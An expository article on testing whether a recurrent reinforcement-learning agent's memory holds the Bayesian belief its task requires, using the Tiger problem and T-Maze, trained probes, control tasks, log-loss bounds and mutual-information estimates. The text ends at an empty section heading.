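# Testing whether a recurrent agent's learned belief state holds what its task requires

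## Hidden states, beliefs and the memory of a recurrent agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Often it cannot observe everything relevant to the choice, as when a robot in a large building sees only one stretch of corridor, so it needs a record of what it has observed so far. A recurrent neural network keeps that record as a vector of numbers, which it updates with each new observation. Researchers often call this vector a learned belief state, supposing that it functions as a probability distribution over the things the agent cannot see. Training does not guarantee this, because it adjusts the network's weights to raise reward or reduce some prediction error, and the vector ends up holding whatever information helped with that.

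Researchers test what an agent's memory holds by decoding it, comparing it with the exact Bayesian answer, altering it and watching the agent's actions, or examining the agent's reward and prediction error. All of these methods require some idea of what the memory should hold, which comes from the theory of decisions under partial observation.

### The exact belief

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward that depends on s and a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). The agent does not see s′, but receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a). It aims for a high return, the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. It can base its actions only on the history, the full sequence of observations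 and actions so far.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, split the agent into two parts. A state estimator turns the history into a belief, and a policy turns the belief into an action. The exact belief b is the probability distribution over states given the history. When an agent with belief b takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

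b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief to give the probability of each new state before the observation arrives. The factor in front of the sum reweights each state by how likely the observation is in that state. The denominator is the same for every s′ and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

An example from the same paper applies the formula to four cells in a row. The third is a goal that the agent would recognise, and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. At first the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary cells. It moves east and does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 0.10 for the first cell, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After it moves east again and still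 does not see the goal, these values become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent can now be fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, even though every observation has been the same.

The belief b can replace the history because it contains everything the agent needs to choose the best action. The expected reward of an action is the average of its rewards over the states, weighted by b. The probability of each possible next observation also depends on the history only through b, and the next belief follows from b, a and o. Two histories that lead to the same belief therefore have the same expected future rewards under every plan of action, so the agent doesn't need to remember which one occurred. A summary that keeps all the information needed for a given purpose is called a sufficient statistic. Lambrechts's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision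 Processes*, credits the result to Karl Åström's work of 1965. It also cites Charlotte Striebel's work from the same year to show that statistics other than the belief may also be sufficient, which is important when testing a network.

### Why agents learn a memory instead

Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, identify two limits of the belief approach: it takes a lot of computation, and it needs the model. An agent that learns by trial and error does not have T and O, so it cannot apply the formula. Even when the model is known, the belief can be too large to compute. It has one entry for every state, so its dimension grows linearly with the number of states, as *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) points out. The number of states also grows quickly, since ten independent yes-or-no facts about the world make 1,024 of them. With continuous states, the sum becomes an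 integral that usually has no tractable solution. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, still give the computation needed for the exact belief as the reason deep reinforcement learning summarises the history in a learned vector.

Sinha and Mahajan use the term "agent state" for any summary that the agent can update from its previous value, the last action and the newest observation. A window of the last few observations is a simple case. The exact belief is another, and so is the memory of a recurrent network. (Whether a given summary loses anything depends on formal conditions about what it can predict.) Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set the last two side by side. Writing m for the memory:

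bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

mₜ = u(mₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The function f is Bayes' rule with the true model built in, while u is the network, whose weights are set by training. Both take the same inputs and return an updated summary, so a sufficiently flexible network could learn to carry out f in its own encoding. The literature usually calls m the network's "hidden state", but "memory" is less easily confused with the hidden state of the world.

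*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) treats the agent's memory as an approximation to its belief state, limited by the network's capacity and data. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) describes this as the standard interpretation of a recurrent policy, though its title suggests a different one.

The shared form proves little, however, because a rule that only counts steps also has it, and so does a rule that never changes m. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks to predict future reward in a simulated version of a task for mice. In the task, an odour announces a drop of liquid that arrives after a variable delay or, on a tenth of trials, not at all. The exact belief in their model of the task has 25 entries. Networks with only two units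 still learned to estimate future reward accurately, but their memories encoded the belief noticeably less well than those of larger networks. Training may therefore produce a memory that resembles the belief, but good performance on this task did not require one.

### The Tiger problem

The Tiger problem, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to explain what good policies look like, is small enough to work through by hand. An agent stands before two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Listening gives a reward of −1 and reports the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door gives +10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

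With no information, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average. If the agent listens once and hears the tiger on the left, its belief that the tiger is there rises to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the reward of −1 for listening again. If the second report agrees with the first, the belief rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. In general, opening a door that is safe with probability p is worth 10p − 100(1 − p), which breaks even at p = 100/110, or about 0.91. An agent with only one action left should open the door at p = 0.90, because listening instead would give a reward of −1.

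The most probable state is the same whether its probability is 0.85 or 0.97, but the best action differs. An agent that remembered only the more likely side therefore could not tell when to stop listening, which is why Kaelbling and colleagues insist that a belief must include the degree of uncertainty.

It need not do so as a probability. Each report of "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, about 5.7, and each report of "right" divides them by the same number. The order of the reports therefore doesn't matter, only the number of left reports minus the number of right reports. The best long-run policy for an agent that starts from even odds is to keep listening until one side leads by two, so this agent only needs to remember a count that runs from −2 to 2 and returns to zero when a door opens. Someone who inspected the agent for a stored probability would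 not find one, although the exact belief can be calculated from the count with a fixed formula.

How much memory is enough depends on the details of the task. When listening is right only 65% of the time, the optimal policy waits for a lead of five before opening a door. By the formula above, a lead of four already gives a belief of about 0.92, which is past the break-even point. But opening a door then would earn only about 1.5 on average, and listening further has a higher expected return, even after the penalty for listening. The belief at which an optimal agent opens a door can therefore be higher than the break-even point.

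### The T-Maze

In the T-Maze, an agent must remember one certain fact for a long time, whereas in the Tiger problem it must accumulate weak evidence. Bakker designed the T-Maze in *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* to test the LSTM, a recurrent architecture that can retain information over long spans. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a "road sign" shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the far end. The sign is visible only from the starting position. The cells of the corridor all look the same, but the junction looks different. The agent receives a reward of 4 for a correct turn and −0.1 for a wrong turn or for standing still.

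An agent that walks straight to the junction must remember the sign for the whole length of the corridor, which Bakker varied from 5 to 70 steps. A window of recent observations fails once the corridor is longer than the window. The agent has to remember only one bit, however long the corridor is.

### The full belief and the part the task needs

The exact belief contains far more than one bit. In the version of the maze that Lambrechts and colleagues use, the state consists of the agent's position and the treasure's side. A corridor of length 50 gives 102 states before the episode ends. As long as every move succeeds, the history determines the state, because the sign gives the side and the moves give the position. An optimal agent visits all 102 states equally often, so knowing the current one amounts to log₂ 102, or about 6.67 bits. In Bakker's maze, an agent can act well without tracking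 its position because the junction is recognisable. It can walk until the junction appears and then turn as the sign indicated.

Position does affect how much reward the agent can expect. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Lambrechts and colleagues apply, the treasure is worth about 1.5 to an agent at the start of the corridor and 4 to an agent at the junction. Position is therefore useful to a network that must estimate its expected return, but not to one that only outputs actions. Task-relevant information can mean the distinctions between histories that change which action is best, or those that change how much reward the agent can expect. If a test finds that a memory lacks position, the memory is defective only under the second meaning.

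Other parts of a belief are relevant in neither sense. Lambrechts and colleagues deliberately built such a case by adding state variables that drift at random, giving the agent noisy observations of them, and letting them affect nothing else. The exact belief of the enlarged problem has to track these variables, but an agent that ignores them loses no reward. Bakker had earlier seen a possible advantage here for learning from reward without a model, since the network may then work out the hidden state only as precisely as it needs to earn more reward. A poor match between a memory and the full belief is therefore weak evidence against the memory until one knows which part is missing.

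The information a task requires also changes within an episode. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) analyzes a task with two binary decisions, a grasp and then a placement, that depend on information from earlier in the episode. Until the grasp, the policy must distinguish all four combinations of the decisions, which takes 2 bits. It needs 1 bit between the grasp and the placement, and none afterwards. The policy can also drop a distinction before its last use if a later observation will restore it in time. For example, if the T-Maze had a second road sign just before the junction, an agent could forget the first one without performing worse. The result of a test therefore depends on when it examines the memory as well as what it looks for.

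### Three claims in one phrase

"The memory captures the belief" can mean at least three things, whether the belief is the full one or only the part the task needs. The belief can be present in the memory, meaning that some function, however complicated, recovers it. It can be easy to read out, meaning that a simple function, such as a weighted sum of the memory's entries, recovers it. Or the policy can use it, meaning that the agent would act differently if that part of its memory were different.

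In the T-Maze, a network can store the sign's direction in a form that is hard to read out, or store it without using it. A network of the first kind might keep two binary units during the walk. The first unit holds a random bit, and the second holds the same bit if the sign pointed north and the opposite bit if it pointed south. The two units together determine the sign exactly, but neither carries any information about it alone, and no weighted sum of them with a threshold separates north from south. A network of the second kind might store the sign only in a single unit that has no connection, direct or indirect, to the outputs that select actions. Anyone who examined that unit could read off the sign without error, but the agent would still turn correctly only half the time.

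If a policy acts on information that the current observation does not show, its memory must contain that information. The information may still be hard to read out at some steps. For example, the first network could recombine its two units when it reaches the junction and turn correctly, even though a simple readout halfway down the corridor would find nothing.

People often treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. For instance, Nasir and colleagues note that a decoder's accuracy does not distinguish a variable that is easy to extract from one that a decoder recovers only with a great deal of data. Finding a variable in the hidden state also does not show that the network has learned anything about the task, because Hennig and colleagues could recover part of the belief even from networks with random, untrained weights.

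Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, contrasted a "black-box" evaluation of a learned memory, which measures performance on a task, with a "glass-box" evaluation, which predicts the true state of the world from the memory. In one demonstration, an agent wanders through a square room and sees only the five-by-five patch around it. At first, a classifier's predictions from the agent's memory are spread over many positions. When the top wall comes into view at step 32, they narrow to three neighbouring states, and about 20 steps later only the correct one is left. The memory evidently held the agent's uncertainty as well as its likely position, in a form that a trained classifier could recover. But the agent moved at random, without using its memory, so the experiment could not show whether a policy would have used the information the classifier found.

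## Reading the belief out of the memory with a trained decoder

The classifier that Guo and colleagues trained on their agent's memory is a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen quantity from the memory of a network whose weights are fixed. A probe's score depends on the memory, but also on the probe's power, the data and the quantity it predicts, so a good experiment separates these influences.

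### Running the experiment

The experimenter trains the agent and then freezes it, so that fitting the decoder cannot alter the memory. The frozen agent then acts in a simulator for many episodes. At every step the experimenter saves the memory along with the true state, which is available in the simulator but hidden from the agent. Each saved memory should already include the newest observation, because pairing an older memory with the current state would test the agent's forecast of that state instead of its updated belief.

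The experimenter then assigns whole episodes, rather than single steps, to either training or scoring, because steps from one episode resemble each other. In the T-Maze, the sign's direction is the same at every step of an episode. Suppose the memory has lost the sign but keeps some accidental trace of the episode, such as noise in an early observation. A flexible probe trained on step 20 could use that trace to output the same label at step 21, and would seem to be decoding the sign. *Auditing Finite-Lag Statistics of Recurrent Representations* (2026) guards against this when decoding input bits from recurrent networks by keeping all the altered versions of one sequence in the same part of the data.

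The simplest probe is linear. For each possible state, it computes a weighted sum of the memory's entries, and a fixed function called the softmax turns the sums into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more layers of nonlinear units between the memory and these sums. Either probe is fitted on the training episodes and scored only on the held-out episodes.

### What the probe should predict

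The true state is the easiest target because the simulator supplies it, without any need to compute a belief. A probe trained on true states can still reveal uncertainty. If the state was A 70% of the time when the memory had a certain value, the probe minimises its log loss by giving A a probability of 0.7. Its output therefore estimates the belief that the memory supports.

If the decoder is trained to predict the exact belief, the experimenter can check directly whether the memory holds the right degree of uncertainty. Computing the exact belief requires the true model and a world small enough to apply Bayes' rule. The usual score is R², the share of the variance in the belief's entries that the decoder reproduces. R² weights each entry by how much it varies, regardless of how much it matters to the task, so irrelevant variables like those Lambrechts and colleagues added can lower the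 score of a memory that holds everything the task needs.

Decoding a single task variable, such as the sign's direction in the T-Maze, avoids that difficulty, but the experimenter has to know in advance which variable the task needs, and the result covers only that variable. One compromise is to probe every variable separately. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) does this for simulated pendulums, carts and arms, with one probe for each coordinate of the simulator's state, so that well-decoded positions don't mask badly decoded velocities, as they could in an average.

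A decoder may also recover the state about as accurately from a bad system as from a good one. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared four versions of a learned model that a planner uses to push an object to a goal. Linear probes recovered the state with an R² of 0.89 or 0.90 from all four, but the success rate ranged from 49% to 93%.

### What the log loss measures

Accuracy measures how often the state the probe rates most probable is the true one, ignoring the probabilities it assigns. Log loss depends on the probability the probe gives to the true state. At a single step, a probability of 0.85 gives a loss of 0.23 bits, and a probability of 0.15 gives a loss of 2.74 bits. Log loss also has a precise meaning when the exact belief is available for comparison.

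Let S be the state at some step, H the history and Z the memory (the vector m of the previous section). Consider all the occasions on which the memory has the value z, and let p(s | z) be the true probability of state s on those occasions. If the probe outputs q(s | z), its average log loss is

Σₛ p(s | z) log₂ [1 / q(s | z)] = Σₛ p(s | z) log₂ [1 / p(s | z)] + Σₛ p(s | z) log₂ [p(s | z) / q(s | z)]

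The first sum on the right does not contain q. It is the uncertainty about the state that remains once z is known, and no probe can have a log loss below it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The best possible probe therefore outputs p(s | z). L(Z) denotes its log loss, averaged over all values of the memory.

The same argument applies to a predictor that has the whole history. Its best output is p(s | h), which is the exact belief by definition. Write L(H) for the belief's average log loss. The network computes its memory from the history, so anyone who has the history learns nothing further about the state from the memory. L(H) is thus also the uncertainty that remains when both are known, and the difference between the two losses is

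L(Z) − L(H) = I(S; H | Z)

The right-hand side is a conditional mutual information. It is the amount of information about the state, in bits, that the history holds and the memory has lost. It is zero only if histories that lead to the same memory also lead to the same belief, in which case the belief is a function of the memory.

A trained probe is rarely the best possible one. Its expected loss minus the belief's expected loss equals I(S; H | Z) plus the probe's average divergence from p(s | z), so on average this gap is an upper bound on what the memory has lost. A small gap is good evidence that little is missing, but a large one may come from the probe. On a finite set of held-out episodes, the gap can still be too small by chance. The bound does not hold on the training episodes, where an overfitted probe can have a lower loss than the exact belief.

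In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) derived the same relation for language models. They compared a network's representation of a word with a processed version of it, and proved that the difference in information is a conditional mutual information. Replacing their representation with the history, and the processed version with the memory, gives the identity above. They had to estimate both losses with trained probes, so the error of their estimate is the difference between two divergences and can have either sign. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that this error is small when both probes fit about equally well. The exact belief has no fitting error, so the error in the POMDP gap has a known sign.

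### Two listens in the Tiger problem

After an agent in the Tiger problem has listened twice, its memory might hold only the last report or both reports.

The last report is correct 85% of the time. The best probe on the last-report memory gives that side a probability of 0.85, and its average log loss is

0.85 × log₂(1/0.85) + 0.15 × log₂(1/0.15) ≈ 0.61 bits

With both reports in memory there are two cases. The reports agree with probability 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and the belief in the reported side is then about 0.97, which leaves 0.195 bits of uncertainty. They disagree with probability 0.255, and the belief returns to one half, which leaves a full bit. The average is

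0.745 × 0.195 + 0.255 × 1 ≈ 0.40 bits

The accuracy of this second probe is 0.745 × 0.97 + 0.255 × 0.5, or 85%, the same as with one report. A second report either raises the probability of the side the last report named to 0.97 or lowers it to 0.5, so the other side never becomes more probable.

| Memory after two listens | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Information lost, I(S; H \| Z) (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
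| Nothing | 50% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Last report only | 85% | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Both reports | 85% | 0.40 | 0 |

The 0.21 bits determine whether opening a door is ever worthwhile. With only the last report, an agent with one action left should listen, for a reward of −1. An agent with both reports can open a door when they agree, for an average reward of about +6.7, and listen when they don't. Its last action is therefore worth an average of 0.745 × 6.7 − 0.255 × 1, or about +4.7. Accuracy alone would not distinguish the two memories.

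The same example shows how a probe can overestimate the loss. A network could store the last report in one unit and, in another, whether the two reports agreed. The two units together determine both reports, so no information is missing. But a linear probe for the tiger's side cannot use the agreement unit. Agreement makes "left" more probable if the last report was "left" and less probable if it was "right", so no single weight on that unit helps. The best linear probe ignores it and has a log loss of 0.61 bits, which makes the memory appear to have lost 0.21 bits. An MLP with a few hidden units would eliminate this apparent loss.

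### How powerful the probe should be

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the experimenter should always choose the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate. This is correct as an account of what a memory contains, but they also pointed out an awkward consequence. A network's representations are vectors of real numbers, and two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same vector. If every sentence produces a distinct vector, the vectors contain all the information in the sentences.

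If every history leaves a recurrent agent with a slightly different memory, I(S; H | Z) is zero, even for a network with random weights, because the whole history can in principle be recovered from the memory's far decimal places. *Conditional probing* (2021) concludes from this kind of argument that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information. It instead uses "V-information", which measures how much a representation helps functions from a chosen family, such as linear ones, make predictions. Both log losses in the identity can then be real properties of the world, while the measured gap depends on both the memory and the family of probes.

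The choice of decoder family should depend on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the memory contains the belief, the probe should be the strongest the data can support. If the claim is that the rest of the agent could easily read the belief, the probe should resemble whatever reads the memory, often a single linear layer that scores the actions. Even with a matching probe, the result depends on what the probe is trained to predict. In the network with the agreement unit, a linear layer can choose the best action every time. The score for opening the right-hand door rises with a last report of "left" and with agreement, and exceeds a fixed score for listening only when both hold. A linear probe for the best action would therefore succeed on this memory, even though the memory would look deficient if the probe were trained to predict the tiger's side.

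Results from both a linear and a nonlinear probe are therefore more useful than either alone. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) compares the two on learned simulators of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Their scores for recovering the game state differed by at most 0.06, so most of what the nonlinear probes found was already in nearly linear form.

A strong probe also makes it harder to tell whether the agent or the probe did the inference. If the agent's memory merely stored the last ten reports in the Tiger problem, an MLP probe could count them and output the exact belief. The information would be present in the memory, as Pimentel and colleagues insist, but the probe would have done the Bayesian inference. This concern motivates the control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019).

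### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model, for each word's part of speech. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained an identical probe to predict these labels. Since the labels have no linguistic content, a probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

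A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but far better at memorising. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units barely changed its accuracy on parts of speech (97.2%) and lowered its accuracy on the control to 80.6%. Using fewer training sentences or penalising large weights could also raise selectivity, but dropout, the usual remedy, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably raise it. On a harder task about sentence structure, the most accurate probes were MLPs even after this tuning, so a small probe can miss information that is present.

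An agent's memory needs a different control, because a probe can often use elapsed time as a shortcut. In the mouse task of Hennig and colleagues, much of the belief follows from how long ago the odour came. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem in language models. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed, which is more likely for states from early positions. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so position remains as useful as before but nothing else in the state helps predict the label. The real probes beat the shuffled control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26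 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An experimenter with a recurrent agent could likewise shuffle labels among steps with the same elapsed time.

Selectivity remains the standard check, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, interprets a high value as a sign that the representation really encodes the property. That reading overstates what a high value shows, and it judges low values too harshly. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had shown to be the most selective scored 74.5% on the control task, which would have made it the least selective. The control labels are random, but they depend on the word, which the representation encodes. A high control score may therefore reflect the contents of the representation as much as the probe's capacity. In an agent, attaching random labels to observations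 would similarly lower the selectivity score of a memory that clearly retains the newest observation.

*What Should Embeddings Embed?* (2024) offers a control without random labels. It probes language models for information that prediction requires, and then for content of apparently similar difficulty that prediction does not require. TheL second kind is harder to recover. In the Tiger problem, the equivalent of this second kind is the order of two conflicting reports, which does not affect the belief. A memory that has discarded the order but kept the count is organised around the belief rather than merely recording the past.

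### Baselines and other policies

Some baselines are used to check whether a probe scores better than it could without reading the memory. For accuracy, the baseline is to always guess the most common class, which can give high accuracy. For example, in a T-Maze with a corridor of length 50, an agent that walks straight to the end is short of the junction on 50 of its 51 steps, so guessing "not at the junction" is right 98% of the time. For log loss, the baseline is to predict the overall frequency of each state at every step.

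A recent-observation baseline receives the newest observation, or the last few, instead of the memory. Without this baseline, an experimenter may credit the memory with information that the agent can currently see. *Conditional probing* measures what the memory adds by training one probe on the baseline's input alone and another on that input together with the memory, then comparing their losses. In the Tiger problem after two listens, a memory of both reports gives 0.21 bits more information about the tiger's location than the last report alone, but it doesn't improve the probe's accuracy. In the middle of the T-Maze corridor, the baseline predicts the sign only at chance, so any success there must come from memory.

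An untrained network of the same size and architecture is a further baseline, because random recurrent weights can preserve enough of the past for a probe to decode a lot from them. We can credit training only if the probe decodes the belief more accurately from the trained network than from the untrained one.

The agent's own behaviour can also make a probe's result misleading. In a T-Maze with a wide corridor, for example, the agent might walk along the north wall whenever the sign pointed north. A probe would then decode the sign's direction from the memory at every step, although the memory might only be registering the nearby wall. Running episodes in which another policy chooses the actions would break the link between the sign and the agent's position. The experimenter can score the original probe on these episodes to test whether the encoding stays the same, or train a new probe on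 them to test whether the information survives in any form.

Lambrechts and colleagues ran a test of this kind by estimating the mutual information between the memory and the exact belief. They fed their trained networks histories in which some of the actions were random, up to a fully random policy. The information about the belief still rose during training under all of these policies, but it was lower the more random the actions were. The update the networks learned therefore still works, though less well, when the actions differ from those the networks were trained to take.

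### Networks trained only to predict value

The experiments of Hennig and colleagues put most of this design into practice. They asked whether a network comes to hold the belief when its training never mentions hidden states. The network's only output was an estimate of value, the discounted sum of future rewards. Temporal-difference learning adjusted all of its weights to reduce the squared error

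(rₜ + γV̂ₜ₊₁ − V̂ₜ)²

where V̂ₜ is the estimate at step t, rₜ the reward and γ the discount factor, 0.93. Each estimate thus moves towards the reward that arrives plus the discounted next estimate.

Each step in the simulated mouse task lasts 0.2 seconds, and the reward follows the odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In one version every odour leads to a reward, and in the other, one trial in ten has no reward. In the second version, the network must therefore infer from the lack of a reward so far whether one is still coming. By Bayes' rule, the probability that no reward is coming starts at 0.10 when the odour appears, rises to about 0.21 after two seconds without a reward, and reaches 1 once the last possible moment has passed. Twelve networks were trained on each version, each with 50 gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Two new sessions of 1,000 trials were then recorded,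 one for fitting the probes and one for scoring them. Before fitting, noise was added to each unit at 5% of its normal variation so that a probe could not exploit minute differences between memories. Other noise levels led to the same main conclusions.

A linear readout of the memory explained 61% of the variance in the exact belief when every trial had a reward, and 67% when some did not. Before training, the figures for the same networks were 38% and 41%. The gain is notable because the training target was one number per step, while the belief has 25 entries. The true value in this task is a weighted sum of those entries, so a network could in principle track that sum and little else.

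The paper also reports a linear classifier trained to predict the true state, and compares its log loss with that of the exact belief, as in the identity above. The trained networks came close to the belief's score and easily beat the untrained ones. Because the classifier was linear, the small remaining gap is an upper estimate of what the memories had lost. This result looks better than the regression's R² of 0.67, perhaps partly because the two readouts differ in form. The regression needs the probabilities to be weighted sums of the memory's entries, while the classifier only needs their logarithms to be weighted sums, up to a constant. In the Tiger problem, for example, the log odds are proportional to the running count of reports, so a memory that kept this count would fit the classifier perfectly but the regression only roughly.

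A second task gave similar results. Each block of five trials had either small rewards or rewards ten times larger, and the network had to infer which kind of block it was in from the rewards it received. The exact belief had 44 entries. The belief and the true state were again both easier to decode after training than before.

In all of these tasks, the observations arrive regardless of what the animal or network does, so the results concern prediction, not the choice of actions. *Echo of Bayes*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, studies the memories that agents learn to solve partially observable tasks without a model of the world. Its hypothesis is that these memories implement approximate Bayesian inference. In two environments where the experimenter knew the true state but the agent did not, probes on the trained recurrent networks reconstructed belief distributions that closely matched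 the correct ones.

The match is direct evidence that a probe can recover the belief from those memories. It doesn't establish the hypothesis that the network itself performs the inference, because a strong enough probe could reconstruct the same belief from a memory full of raw observations. The hypothesis is supported to the extent that a simple probe succeeds on the memory but fails when given the recent observations directly.

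## Comparing the memory with the exact Bayesian belief

A probe tests only for the quantity that the experimenter chose to decode. An experimenter who can compute the exact belief can also estimate the mutual information between the memory and the belief, which reflects any kind of statistical dependence between them. Learning to predict the belief from the memory, and the memory from the belief, also shows whether the memory keeps distinctions that the belief discards.

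### Information about the belief

Let Z be the memory and B the exact belief at a randomly chosen step. Their mutual information I(Z; B) measures, in bits, how much knowing the memory reduces uncertainty about the belief. If the belief takes finitely many values, I(Z; B) can't exceed the belief's entropy H(B), and it reaches H(B) only when the belief is a function of the memory.

Information about the belief is different from information about the hidden state. After two listens in the Tiger problem, the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.97, 0.5 or 0.03, with probabilities of about 0.37, 0.26 and 0.37. This belief has an entropy of 1.56 bits, although the tiger's side has only one bit. A memory of the last report alone has 0.75 bits of information about the belief. A memory of only whether the two reports agreed has 0.82 bits, because it separates the undecided belief from the two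 confident ones. The second memory scores higher even though it can't be used to tell which door is safe. Mutual information depends on how often beliefs differ, but not on whether the difference matters for the task.

Lambrechts and colleagues estimated I(Z; B) with MINE, the mutual information neural estimator, which Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*. MINE relies on a formula of Donsker and Varadhan. For any function T that assigns a score to a pair of a memory and a belief,

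I(Z; B) ≥ E₁[T(z, b)] − ln E₂[exp T(z, b)]

E₁ is the average over real pairs, in which the memory and the belief come from the same step. E₂ is the average over mismatched pairs, which the experimenter creates by shuffling the beliefs among the steps. The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of the ratio between a pair's probability among the real pairs and its probability among the mismatched pairs, plus any constant. MINE makes T a neural network and trains it to maximise the right-hand side, whose final value is the estimate. The estimate is in nats, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits.

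Suppose a memory and a belief each contain only the direction of the sign in the T-Maze. They always match in real pairs and match half the time in shuffled ones. If T is c for a match and −c for a mismatch, the right-hand side is c − ln[(eᶜ + e⁻ᶜ)/2]. This is 0.82 bits for c = 1 and 0.996 bits for c = 3, and it approaches the true value of one bit from below as c grows.

In practice the network trains on small batches, and taking the logarithm of a batch average biases the gradient. Belghazi and colleagues reduce the bias by replacing the batch average with a moving average over many batches.

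### Particles in place of a continuous belief

If the state is a position on a continuous map, the belief is no longer a finite vector, so Lambrechts and colleagues use a particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of sampled states called particles. The filter draws the first particles from the distribution of initial states and weights each by the probability of the first observation in that state. At every later step, it resamples the particles in proportion to their weights, so those that fit the observations tend to be copied and the others tend to be dropped. It then moves each particle at random according to the true dynamics and reweights it by the probability of the new observation. This avoids the integral in Bayes' rule but still requires the true model.

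The order of the particles has no meaning, so the scoring network must ignore it. The experimenters therefore used an architecture called Deep Sets, which passes every particle through the same small network and adds up the outputs. The scoring network receives the processed sum along with the memory. If the particles are fair samples from the belief, they contain no more information about the memory than the belief does, so using them in place of the belief can lower the true mutual information but cannot raise it.

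### Five tasks and five kinds of recurrent cell

Lambrechts and colleagues trained their networks to estimate the return that each action would lead to if the agent acted optimally afterwards. They did not use the exact belief in training. They compared the LSTM and the GRU with a simplified gated cell (MGU) and two bistable cells (BRC and nBRC), which are designed to hold information for a long time. They trained each type of cell four times on each task. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy, recorded memories and beliefs, and estimated the mutual information between the two.

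Three of the tasks were T-Mazes. Two had corridors of length 50 and 100, and the third had a corridor of length 50 in which the agent moves in a random direction with probability 0.3. In Mountain Hike, an agent crosses a map towards a summit while observing only a noisy measurement of its altitude, and its reward is higher on high ground. In Varying Mountain Hike, the agent also starts facing an unknown direction.

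The return and the estimated information both rose during training, and over all the measurements they were positively correlated in every task:

| Task | Linear correlation, all cells | Linear correlation, lowest and highest cell type | Rank correlation, all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 50 | 0.82 | 0.73, 0.93 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, length 100 | 0.53 | 0.36, 0.69 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, length 50, random moves | 0.55 | 0.29, 0.80 | 0.64 |
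| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.43, 0.74 | 0.30 |
| Varying Mountain Hike | 0.60 | 0.30, 0.67 | 0.62 |

The value of 0.82 is the highest of the five. The ranking of the cells also changed from task to task. The BRC was among the best in the shorter T-Mazes, where its information about the belief was high, and among the worst in Varying Mountain Hike, where that information was low.

The T-Maze without random moves offers a check on the estimator. With a corridor of length 50, an optimal agent's belief has an entropy of log₂ 102, or about 6.67 bits, which is the most information the memory could hold about it. The best networks had estimates of about 6.5 bits, so MINE found nearly all of that information. For the corridor of length 100, the maximum is log₂ 202, or 7.66 bits, and the best estimates were about 7.0. Either the memories had lost the remaining 0.66 bits or the estimator had missed them.

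No network with less than about 5 bits of information achieved the maximum return in either of these mazes. With random moves, the best policies had at least 4.5 bits. An agent needs only one bit, the sign's direction, to turn correctly, and most of the rest must concern its position, so these figures are not the amount of information the task requires. A high total also doesn't guarantee that the memory holds the sign's direction. The maze has 51 positions, so a memory that tracked the position perfectly but had forgotten the sign would have log₂ 51, or 5.67 bits. That is more than either figure, but the agent would still turn the wrong way half the time.

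### Relevant and irrelevant variables

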